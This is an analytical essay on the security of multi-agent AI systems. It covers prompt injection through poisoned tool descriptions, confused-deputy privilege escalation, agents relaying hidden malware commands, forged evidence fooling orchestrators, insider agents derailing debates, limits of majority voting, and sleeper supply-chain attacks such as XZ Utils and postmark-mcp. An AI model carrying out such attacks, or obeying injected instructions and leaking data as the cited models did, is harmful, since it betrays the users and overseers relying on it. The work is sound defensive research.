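| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

### Would better training solve the problem?

Anthropic's results are the best evidence that it might. Its newer models did much better than its older ones against the same attacks. The older models tested, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, failed in 12.5% and 14.5% of runs, while the three newer ones each failed in less than 2%.

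Progress elsewhere is less regular. Mistral's newer large model did about twice as badly as its predecessor, and the fairly small Gemma 3 did better than GPT-5.5, so a stronger model is not necessarily safer. Earlier benchmarks even suggested that stronger models were less safe. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that MCPTox, which covered 45 real MCP servers and 353 tools, found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), attacks that tried to make the agent run a command succeeded 96% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet, 81% against the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 15% against the small Qwen3 32B. A model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's. Anthropic's later results indicate that training can overcome this tendency, but only if developers design it to do so.

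The low success rates may also understate the risk. Shaikh and Montaruli took their attacks from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. They also did not adapt the wording to each model, as a determined attacker would. They cite separate work in which an adaptive method roughly doubled the success rate of fixed attacks. Recognising an attack does not always stop a model from obeying it. In four of the ten runs where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection but still carried out the instruction.

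Even a 1.5% success rate matters when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 95%. At 0.4%, it would still be about 55%. This calculation is too simple because real attempts are not independent. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran their experiment twice, 93.5% of the individual results were the same, so an attacker probably gains little by sending identical text again.

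Varying the text is easy, though. For the passport attack, TrendAI had agents write 200 texts and tried each on 13 models, a total of 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that fully or partly leaked data in response to at least one text. An attacker can do this on a private copy of a similar agent, where failures alert nobody, and send the office only the version that worked. Failures against the real target are riskier for the attacker, because a refusal can reveal the attack if someone at the office reads it. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description.

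A poisoned description also reaches every agent that loads it. If 10,000 agents connect to the server and 1.5% of them comply, one piece of text misdirects 150 agents. Deceiving each agent once may be enough, since one altered setting can affect every later session.

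## How much harm can one compromised agent do through the others?

An attacker who controls the office researcher can read only the project folder. But the researcher writes to agents with wider access, and acting on what it writes is part of their job.

A compromised agent can get a more privileged agent to act for it or hand over a secret, for instance by telling the executor that Dana's message needs the payroll file attached. This requires persuading only one agent with the right access. When several agents decide something together, a compromised agent can also argue for the wrong decision until the honest agents adopt it, but it then has to change several agents' answers.

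### Borrowing another agent's access

An agent that acts for a less privileged one is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which an agent that lacks permission for an action launches a new agent to take it. The office supervisor could do this because it can start other agents.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces how such a request travels. A user asks an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator forwards this request to a finance subagent but omits the original task's read-only limit. The payment service accepts the subagent's call because its credential is valid. The service can verify the caller's identity but has no way to detect that the request originated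 in a stranger's email.

The deputy may also control physical devices. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), an untrusted search agent joined a household system that included an agent for the door locks. The search agent had no access to the locks, but it got the lock agent to act by sending it messages. The attack also worked when the search agent was benign and the instruction to contact the lock agent came from a web page it had retrieved.

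Agents can leak secrets in response to ordinary requests. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes tests in which people other than an agent's owner asked it for things. The agents complied with most requests that didn't look harmful. One returned a file of 124 email records, including senders and subject lines, though most had nothing to do with the person asking. The agents refused only openly suspicious requests, such as one to transfer an agent's configuration files. A compromised agent could make the same harmless-looking requests, and the agents around it already expect requests from it.

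### One command by three routes

Does a model obey another agent more readily than it obeys a person or a document? Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models that were current in mid-2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The harmful request was always to decode a hidden program and run it, which gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It reached the model by three routes:

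1. A user typed the request. Seventeen of the 18 models (94.4%) ran the program.
2. The request was hidden, in white text on a white background, in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question. Fifteen models (83.3%) ran the program.
3. An agent retrieved such a document but had no means of running commands, so it passed the command to a second agent that did. All 18 models (100%) ran the program.

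These percentages are the share of models that ran the program at least once, so they don't show how often each model complied. Lupinacci and colleagues gave each model up to 18 attempts per route (six wordings, up to three tries each). A model that complied one time in ten would have about an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of being counted as vulnerable. The gap between 83.3% and 100% comes from three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which ignored the document but ran the program when another agent asked.

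The comparison holds the model and the program constant, so for these three models, how the command arrived probably mattered. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply laxer rules to other agents than to people. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because two other things changed along with the sender. The second agent received the bare command, without the sentences meant to persuade a model to run it, so its input contained less that looked suspicious. Its only job was also to run whatever the calling agent sent. Separating these explanations would require a human user to send the same bare command to the same agent, since the agent might run it regardless of who sent it.

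The test deployments also lacked most of the safeguards that might stop such a command in practice. The researchers kept the system prompts, which set out each agent's role, minimal so they could measure the models' own resistance. Nothing outside the model reviewed a command before it ran. The result is therefore weak evidence about a deployment with an independent check, but it is relevant to the office executor, which also exists to carry out what other agents send.

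### Do newer models resist?

None of the 2026 studies below repeats this comparison exactly. Together, they suggest that newer models are better at refusing crude commands but still rely too heavily on other agents' reports.

In the most informative test, from *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had Claude Code and Codex answer questions about 180 fictional facts from a folder of records containing planted forgeries. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was dated before the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. In some runs the orchestrator, a strong model, read the folder itself. In others it had to have a subagent read it, either a cheaper model or one as strong as the orchestrator. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180.

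| System and forgery | Orchestrator reads | Cheaper subagent reads | Equally strong subagent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false note by a senior archivist | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forged documents | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false note by a senior archivist | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several forged documents | 99 | 122 | not tested |

Delegating to an equally strong subagent made almost no difference. The errors came from having a weaker model read the evidence. In the Claude Code test with several forged documents, the orchestrator always noticed the missing reference line when it read the folder itself, but the cheaper subagent's report mentioned such problems in only 96 of 180 cases. In 21 of those 96 cases, the orchestrator still accepted the false claim, so the subagent's omissions don't explain all of the errors. The orchestrator also took about half as many steps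 when it delegated. It may have stopped checking, although Wang and Mannby did not test this directly.

Both products resisted the forgery when the researchers wrote it as an explicit instruction to automated readers. The forgeries that succeeded looked like records and contained no instructions. This is encouraging about commands like those Lupinacci and colleagues used, but the researchers tested question answering and did not ask any agent to run malware.

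The paper's headline finding, that strong orchestrators almost never fail alone, depends on which forgeries are counted. Codex adopted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 cases without any subagent. When the researchers removed both flaws from that notice, both products failed nearly every time, as expected, because nothing marked it as false. Delegating to a weaker model causes harm when the orchestrator would have caught the problem itself.

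Wang and Mannby also isolated the effect of the route more cleanly than Lupinacci and colleagues did, by delivering an identical false report in two ways. Models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as the result of a subagent's work, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. Models are apparently more likely to accept an answer they requested. By contrast, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that agents acted on requests that claimed authority at similar rates regardless of the sender named. An agent's position in the workflow may therefore influence other agents more than its name does.

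Names still have some effect. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested orchestrators, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3, that each had four subagents. One subagent had a risky goal, such as following instructions hidden in a web page. Swapping the labels that told the orchestrator which subagents belonged to its own model family made it obtain the risky subagent's response almost three times as often. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

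When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response 72.0% of the time, averaged over 16 combinations of model and agent software. Such cases were uncommon, so this rate overstates the problem. Of 27,826 runs, Mao and colleagues count 3,381 (about 12%) in which the risky subagent's advice governed what the system did, and 760 in which it kept its influence after a contradiction. The rate after a contradiction is also a poor guide to the final damage. Kimi K3 sided with the risky subagent in 92.0% of the contradicted cases but had the lowest harm score of any system tested.

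Two less detailed studies suggest what happens after the first agent fails. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a six-agent system and found that hostile messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 43% for hostile text from outside sources, such as responses from online services. Lupinacci and colleagues found the opposite order. In the six-agent system, attacks that spread through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time but did the most damage when they worked, because the orchestrator's output reaches every other agent. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) measured how often later agents repaired an error after a successful injection. The best rate was 22%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for two of the four kinds of attack no model reached 10%.

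### Telling an agent whom to trust

An agent may also reveal a secret when nobody is attacking, just by trying to help a partner. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this with pairs of agents in which one held sensitive information and the other needed help with a task. For example, a project manager might ask for a team's total payroll, and the agent with the records might return every employee's salary. The researchers ran 1,488 exchanges across 19 invented scenarios, setting the information holder's trust in its partner to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.

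They define the over-exposure rate as the share of exchanges in which the agent disclosed more than the minimum the task required. To compute it, they set this minimum to nothing, so that any sensitive item counted. Authorization drift measures how much the rate varies with trust. It is the variance of the three rates, meaning the average squared distance from their mean:

AD = ⅓ × [(r₀.₁ − r̄)² + (r₀.₅ − r̄)² + (r₀.₉ − r̄)²]

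Here r₀.₁ is the over-exposure rate at trust 0.1, and r̄ is the mean of the three rates. For DeepSeek the rates were 0.12, 0.42 and 0.50, which gives a drift of 0.0268. The results for all four models, run with the same agent software, were:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
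| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.0310 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |

Every model disclosed more as trust rose, and the small Llama model changed most. Drift doesn't show the direction of a change, so it has to be read alongside the rates. In one scenario, run with different software, DeepSeek's rate fell from 0.8 to 0.4 as trust increased, but the drift was still positive.

Xu and colleagues tried two defences on DeepSeek and Llama. The first split each secret among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. At the highest trust level, this reduced over-exposure from 0.50 to 0.39 for DeepSeek and from 0.71 to 0.38 for Llama. At the lowest level, however, the rates rose to 0.21 and 0.15. The researchers attribute this to the extra messages, which their strict measure counted as slight exposure. Drift fell by 79.5% and 88.4%, but partly because results at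 low trust got worse.

The other defence added a guardian agent that coached the agent holding the secret and checked its replies before they were sent. At the highest trust level, the share of exchanges that disclosed something sensitive fell to 0.40 for DeepSeek and 0.36 for Llama, and drift fell by 38.4% and 83.6% respectively. With disclosure still this common, neither defence would be enough to protect a payroll file.

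In this study, the experimenters told the models whom to trust. In one scenario, the prompt says that the manager of a gold company trusts an employee very much, or not at all. The warehouse is on fire, and the employee asks for the door code to help save the gold. A manager who gives the code to a fully trusted employee may be reading the prompt correctly, but the study counts this as over-exposure. The experiment therefore shows that models respond strongly to being told to trust someone, but not how they would treat a partner that had earned trust or use a trust score calculated from past behaviour. The agents also had no tools and no memory of earlier exchanges. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) did test earned trust, and found that four capable models checked a partner's work roughly 60–85% less once the partner had proved reliable over repeated games.

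Xu and colleagues also claim that higher trust made the agents more successful at their tasks, which would make the choice of trust level a trade-off. The claim is plausible, since an agent that gets more information can do more with it, but the paper gives little evidence for it. The success figures it quotes for Llama are identical to the model's over-exposure rates.

### An insider in the discussion

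Some systems have several agents discuss a question and settle on an answer together, in the hope that they will correct one another's mistakes. A compromised agent that takes part as a legitimate member, called an insider, can use the discussion to spread a mistake. Two studies by overlapping teams at Tulane University measured how much damage one insider can do among three honest agents.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, tested how well an insider could stop other agents from agreeing in a simple game. Each agent starts at a random whole number from 0 to 20. In every round the agents exchange short messages and may change their numbers, and the honest agents succeed if they all reach the same number within ten rounds. GPT-4o agents succeeded in 95% of games without an insider, 86% with an insider that had only been told to prevent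 agreement, and 83–84% with insiders trained to do so. The researchers call these results preliminary. They ran 50 games with each mix of agent personalities, and in one mix the honest agents agreed more often with an insider than without one, so the small differences between the insiders mean little.

The later study, *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found much larger effects in the same game with agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model. A stronger insider reduced the rate of agreement from 45.8% to 14.0%. These agents often failed to agree even without an insider, so the two studies' attacks aren't directly comparable.

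Ju and colleagues also tested a debate. Four agents answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, then read one another's arguments and revised their answers. The insider argued for a particular wrong option. Over 1,200 debates, the accuracy of the three honest agents fell from 0.689 to 0.254. Only the honest agents took part in the majority vote that decided the final answer, so the insider could influence it only through its arguments, which included false derivations and claims that the group had already agreed.

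Three existing defences, which filter or discount what an agent hears from the others, raised accuracy under attack to between 0.323 and 0.461. For a fourth defence, the researchers collected debates in which the insider had attacked the honest agents, and trained the agents to keep the answers they would have given without the attack. This raised accuracy under attack from 0.254 to 0.688. Accuracy without an insider also rose slightly, to 0.713, which suggests that the training did not make the agents too stubborn to accept good corrections. Against a different persuader from earlier research, their accuracy was 0.681.

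However, the researchers did not retrain the insider against the hardened agents, as a persistent attacker would. The 0.688 is therefore evidence that the defence stops the attacks they tried, but a new attack might do better. The insider's success also depended on which model the other agents ran and on the insider's position in the group. In the number game, it had no effect on agents running Gemma 3 12B, and none when it could communicate with only one other agent. If the number of connections matters in the office too, the supervisor would be the most dangerous insider.

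### When does a majority vote help?

Suppose the office replaces its single validator with five, and an action goes ahead if at least three approve it. Each validator judges correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, so that one validator's mistake makes another's no more likely, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

Voting among the five validators reduces the error rate from 20% to about 6%. But if all five run on the same model and read the same misleading summary, they may fail on the same tasks. In the extreme case they always agree, and the error rate is 20%, the same as with one validator.

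Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose one task in ten contains a forgery that deceives all five validators, their errors on the other tasks are independent, and each validator is still right 80% of the time overall. The vote is then right about 89% of the time. Even a hundred validators couldn't raise this above 90% if the forgeries deceived them all.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the general formula. If each of N agents is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between any two agents' correctness, then the variance of the share of agents that are right is

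p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

When ρ = 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the majority becomes steadily more reliable if p is above one half. When ρ is fixed and positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. For example, if ρ is 0.5, five agents give about the same variance as 1.7 independent agents, and adding more agents cannot bring it below that of two independent ones.

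Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between models that are individually accurate. Using validators from different developers should therefore help somewhat, but less if they are all accurate.

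Requiring more votes doesn't remove the problem. If the five validators err independently, requiring all five to approve would let through about 0.03% of unsafe actions (0.2⁵), but it would also block about two-thirds of legitimate ones (1 − 0.8⁵). If they always err together, the stricter rule changes nothing. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on the votes of 28 models in four tasks, finds that shared errors can change which threshold is best. The office would therefore have to measure how often its validators fail together before choosing a threshold.

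An insider makes independence still harder to achieve. Suppose one of the five validators always votes for the wrong decision, while the other four err independently and are each right 80% of the time. The majority is then right only if at least three of those four are right, which happens 82% of the time, hardly better than a single honest validator. If the insider can also talk to the others and lowers their accuracy to 50%, the majority is right only 31% of the time. Collecting the votes before the validators see one another's arguments would limit the insider to its own vote, but it would also prevent the honest validators from correcting one another. It would not protect against a false summary that all five had read beforehand.

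## What does a clean track record prove about a partner?

If the office can't rely on its agents to outvote an insider, it might prefer partners that have never caused trouble. A partner is any component that another one relies on, as the executor relies on the email tool, and its track record is its observed past behaviour. Suppose the email tool has sent all 300 of its messages correctly. That is good evidence that the tool rarely makes mistakes, but it may be no evidence that its developer isn't waiting for a better moment to steal the mail.

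### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose each message fails independently with the same probability p. The probability of n messages without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 messages, this is about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make it less likely, so after 300 messages without a failure, the office can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug researchers use it when a side effect has not appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in the medical literature back to 1975. The true rate may be far below this limit.

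As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, the office would have to state what it believed about the rate before the first message and then update that belief.

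The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Three hundred nearly identical delivery notices to Dana test much less than 300 varied messages would, and an update to the tool may change conditions overnight. Engineers who assess self-driving cars have the same difficulty whenever the software changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites a method for carrying over evidence from before a change, but the method is based on the assumption that the change was an improvement, which the office can't assume of a hostile update.

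A clean record is also weak evidence unless someone would have been able to notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a study reports none. If the office checks only that Dana received her message, it will count the message as clean even if a copy went to a stranger.

More clean tests can eventually reduce confidence in a system if the tests may not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculated how confident a cautious assessor with some doubt about independence should be that a system meets a reliability target. As clean tests accumulate, confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. The likely reason is that independent tests should eventually produce a failure even if the failure rate is very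 low, so a long enough clean run starts to suggest that the tests all exercise the same behaviour. Confidence doesn't fall in this way if the software may contain no faults at all, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found for simple safety systems in nuclear reactors. It then keeps rising, but levels off below certainty.

### A sleeper's record

A sleeper is an insider that behaves well until it chooses, or something triggers it, to attack. The office can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a clean record should reduce its suspicion that the email tool is one:

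odds after the trial = odds before the trial × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean trial from a sleeper divided by that from an honest partner. If a sleeper behaves exactly like an honest partner until it attacks, this ratio is 1. If the office starts with a 1% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 99, each clean trial multiplies those odds by 1, so the suspicion is still 1% after 300 clean trials or 300,000.

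The rule of three correctly put the sleeper's failure rate during the 300 trials below 1%. The actual rate was zero because the sleeper was holding back its attack. The bound no longer applies once the sleeper starts attacking, because the conditions have changed.

A clean record is evidence that a partner is honest if a hostile one would probably have attacked by now. Suppose a hostile tool had a 1% chance of attacking visibly on each message, while an honest tool never fails. After 300 clean messages, the office should lower its estimate of the chance that the tool is hostile from 1% to about 0.05%. The value of a record therefore depends on how many interactions gave an attacker something worth taking, and on whether anyone would have noticed the theft.

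A perfect record can even be evidence against a partner. If honest tools make a visible mistake in 1% of messages and a sleeper takes care to make none, 300 flawless messages should raise the estimated probability that a tool is a sleeper from 1% to about 17%. Most administrators would sensibly not base a policy on this, since some honest tools are well made and nobody knows their error rate that precisely.

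### A partner that changes hands

An honest partner can also stop being honest, for instance when someone steals its developer's publishing credential. Nobody has measured this risk for email tools, but suppose for illustration that it is 0.5% a month. The probability that the partner is still honest after 24 months is then 0.995²⁴, or about 89%. If the office depends on five such partners with independent risks, the probability that all five are still honest is about 55%.

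A clean record doesn't improve these figures if an attacker who takes over a partner keeps it working normally. It is evidence against a takeover by someone who attacks immediately and visibly, because the office would have noticed. In either case, the record covers only the past, so the risk of a takeover in month 25 is still 0.5%. That risk may be higher, since a component that many people trust is a more attractive target.

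### Sobel's theory of credibility

We have so far assumed that the sleeper is patient. The economist Joel Sobel, in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), explained when patience is worthwhile. In his models, one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can learn about those motives only from the other's actions. Someone becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful work. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend for a while, and at some point benefits from choosing to "cash in on his reputation". Later work on reputation has kept this sequence. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual result as trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust.

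A simple case shows when the enemy cashes in. Suppose the developer of the email tool earns 1 a month from honest service, say in subscription fees, and values income a month away at 90% of income today. Economists call this 0.9 the discount factor. Honest service for ever is then worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A developer without scruples is better off being honest until a single betrayal is worth more than 10, and then betrays the office. A more patient developer, with a discount factor of 0.99, would value honest service at 100 and betray the office only for more than that.

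### Raising access as trust grows

Giving a partner more access as its record lengthens is sound practice when the concern is ordinary faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses aircraft as an example. About a thousand test flights can't show that an aircraft type will safely complete all the flights in its lifetime, which may number between a hundred million and a billion. But they may be enough to justify flying a small fleet for the first six months, and those six months then provide evidence for a larger fleet. This works for design flaws because they don't become more likely to crash a given flight as the fleet grows.

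A sleeper waits for more access before betraying the office. Suppose a betrayal is worth 2 to the developer while the tool can write only to Dana, 8 when it can write to all clients, and 50 when it can read the whole mailbox. The office moves the tool up one level after every six clean months. Betraying at once is worth 2, staying honest forever is worth 10, and stealing the mailbox after twelve honest months is worth about 21 in today's terms. The developer therefore waits the year the tool needs to reach mailbox access under the office's promotion rule, then steals everything.

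The same figures support a reply to this objection. If the office never gives the tool access to anything beyond the client list, the developer can gain at most 8 from betrayal, which is less than the 10 it gets from honest service. The developer then has no reason to attack, even though it has not become trustworthy.

Small stakes can also make a sleeper reveal itself. Suppose an attacker came only to steal and earns nothing from honest service. With a promotion every six months, the attacker still does best to wait for the mailbox, since 50 in a year's time is worth about 14 today. If each promotion took 18 months, the mailbox would be worth only about 1.1 today and the client list 1.2, so the attacker would do best to strike immediately for 2, when there is least to steal.

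*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses this trade-off in general. In its model, a principal chooses how much to entrust to an agent, who may gain enough from betrayal that it must eventually betray. Such agents betray early if the stakes rise slowly, but hold back if they rise fast. The principal does best to start small and increase the stakes gradually, and cooperation with good agents is possible however many bad ones there are. The drawback is that honest partners must also wait, which in the office example would mean three years before full access.

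The argument depends on the betrayal being visible. In Hua and Watson's model, a betrayal ends the relationship at once, but a tool that secretly copies mail can keep earning its fees while it steals. If the office has a 10% chance each month of discovering the theft, stealing beats honest service once it brings in just over 0.9 a month, so even the lowest level of access may be worth abusing. Trust can make this worse, since the models in *Trust Between AI Agents* checked a partner far less once it had proved reliable. If a 70% cut in checking reduced the chance of discovery to 3% a month, a theft worth about 0.3 a month would be enough to beat honest service.

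The office also doesn't know what the attacker stands to gain or lose. A mailbox that seems unimportant to its owner may contain password reset emails for a bank account. And an attacker who can return under a new name loses little when the old one is exposed.

### XZ Utils, 2021–2024

The best-documented sleeper in open-source software worked on XZ Utils, a file-compression package. Several versions of Linux load part of it into the program that handles SSH logins, so control of XZ Utils offered a way into many servers. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan gained that control.

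1. In October 2021, Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch, and more useful patches followed.
2. Between April and June 2022, other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Lasse Collin, who maintained the project as an unpaid hobby, to hand over control. Cox thinks these accounts were probably fakes created for the purpose.
3. By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.
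4. In March 2023, Jia Tan published a release for the first time.
5. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden in files that looked like ordinary test data, and published it in version 5.6.0 the next day. It let the attacker run commands on an affected machine without logging in.
6. On 28 March 2024, the developer Andres Freund reported the backdoor privately. He had been investigating why SSH logins were using so much processor time.

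Jia Tan behaved well and did real work for almost 28 months. Collin confirms in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed both releases that contained the backdoor. Feross Aboukhadijeh, the founder of Socket, told Duo that the attack was very hard to deal with because the attacker was the person authorised to publish.

The case closely fits Sobel's account. Jia Tan had little to gain from betrayal with an early patch, because Collin still had to accept it, and each promotion increased the potential gain. The case also shows a weakness in the advice to start small. In Hua and Watson's model the principal sets the pace, but here the attacker seems to have used fake accounts to pressure Collin to move faster.

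The record may not have been perfectly clean. In June 2023 the project accepted a change that gave the backdoor a place to attach itself. The change came from an account that later promoted the backdoored version. In July, Jia Tan switched off a related feature in the project's automated testing. Cox notes that both changes could have been innocent. A very suspicious expert might have treated them as slight evidence of an attack, with a likelihood ratio just above 1, but claiming that they gave the attack away would be hindsight.

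The timing may also have had an outside cause. In late January 2024, developers of systemd, the component through which the SSH program loaded XZ Utils, mentioned a change they were preparing that would have blocked the attack. Cox reports another researcher's speculation that this hurried the attacker, who would have had less reason to wait if the opportunity was about to disappear.

### postmark-mcp, September 2025

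The package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Its developer copied the code from Postmark's official project and published it on npm under the same name. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every message to the developer's address. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compared version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18 and found no other notable change.

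The tool's clean period lasted only about two days, although Koi and Postmark describe it in ways that suggest a longer deception. Koi, which discovered the theft, stressed that the tool had worked flawlessly for 15 versions, and Postmark said that the impersonator had built trust over 15 versions. Snyk's timeline dates the first version to 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. The Hacker News, a security news site, gives the same first date and puts the release of 1.0.16 on 17 September. Koi also warned that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious, but that is a general warning, and Koi gives no earlier publication date for this package.

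The download figures are consistent with the package's short history. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News reported 1,643 in total, which is about what that rate would produce between 15 September and the package's disappearance by 25 September. Koi's estimate that 300 organisations were affected is a guess, because it assumes that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use.

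Fifteen versions in two days is a very weak record. Even if each version counted as an independent trial, 15 successes would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 18%. Most of the good behaviour also came from Postmark's working code, which the attacker had copied. Users were relying on a familiar name and on a developer who maintained 31 other packages and, according to Koi, had a credible public profile.

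An agent's own record of the tool would not have shown the theft. After sending each email, the tool returned a confirmation that listed the recipient and subject but not the hidden copy. If an office had counted each confirmation as a clean trial, the tool's record would have improved as it stole more emails.

### SleepyDuck, October–November 2025

The SleepyDuck malware arrived in an extension for developers who write in Solidity, a programming language for the Ethereum blockchain. According to The Hacker News, the extension was harmless when it appeared on Open VSX on 31 October 2025 as version 0.0.7. Version 0.0.8, released on 1 November after about 14,000 downloads, gave the attacker remote control of users' machines.

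The attacker almost certainly planned this from the start. The malware looked up its control server's address in a contract, a small program stored on the Ethereum blockchain. The attacker created that contract on 31 October, the day the harmless version appeared. The cloned skills on skills.sh also stayed harmless until they had collected installs.

John Tuckner of Secure Annex, the security company that identified the malware, thinks the attacker probably inflated the download count to move the extension up in search results. This is plausible because 14,000 people are unlikely to have found a new extension within about a day. If he is right, the attacker skipped the slow part of Sobel's model. A false download count can make an extension look reputable to strangers overnight, without the more than two years of useful work that Jia Tan did to earn a reputation.

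## Can a trust score catch a partner that turns?

An attacker who waits before attacking has a clean record at first, but the record may change once the attack begins. Several security designs therefore compute a trust score from each agent or tool's past behaviour and withdraw access when the score falls too low. The office could do this for its email tool. Whether it would help depends on how much harm the tool could do before it lost access, and on whether the office would notice the harm and include it in the score.

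### Counting good and bad acts

Many of these scores use a method from online trading. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed scoring a trader with g good acts and b bad acts as

score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

Seven good acts and one bad one give a score of (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8, and a newcomer scores 0.5. The formula is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible rate of good behaviour is, given the record. The added 1 and 2 come from the starting curve, Beta(1,1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

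Later designs often count each bad act several times, so that trust falls faster than it grows. Suppose the office counts each violation as ten bad acts and cuts off any tool that scores below 0.3. After 100 clean messages, the email tool scores 101/102, or 0.99. One violation lowers this to 101/112, or 0.90, and the tool falls below 0.3 only at its 24th violation. After 300 clean messages, it would take 71 violations, so a sleeper that waits longer can commit more violations before the office cuts it off.

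A threshold of 0.95 would catch the first violation in this example, but it would also cut off a legitimate tool after a single mistake. In either case, the first message would already have been stolen.

Jøsang and Ismail knew that people could exploit a good score. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built up by making honest sales and praising each other. The sale fell through just before the purchase because the buyer became suspicious. The Beta system can make this harder by giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. A hundred delivery notices to Dana would then count for less than a few confidential contracts, and a sleeper would have to handle some valuable mail honestly to earn a high score.

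### What forgetting changes

A partner that turns bad can keep a high score because of its earlier good behaviour. Jøsang and Ismail therefore include a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the counts of good and bad acts before each new act is added. With a factor of 0.9, an act from twenty steps ago counts for only 0.12. As a clean record grows, its good count approaches 10 (the sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), so the score can't exceed 11/12, or about 0.92.

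With forgetting, the score reacts much faster. After a long clean record, one violation with a weight of ten lowers it to 0.48, a second to 0.31 and a third to 0.23. Three violations in a row cut the tool off, compared with 24 without forgetting.

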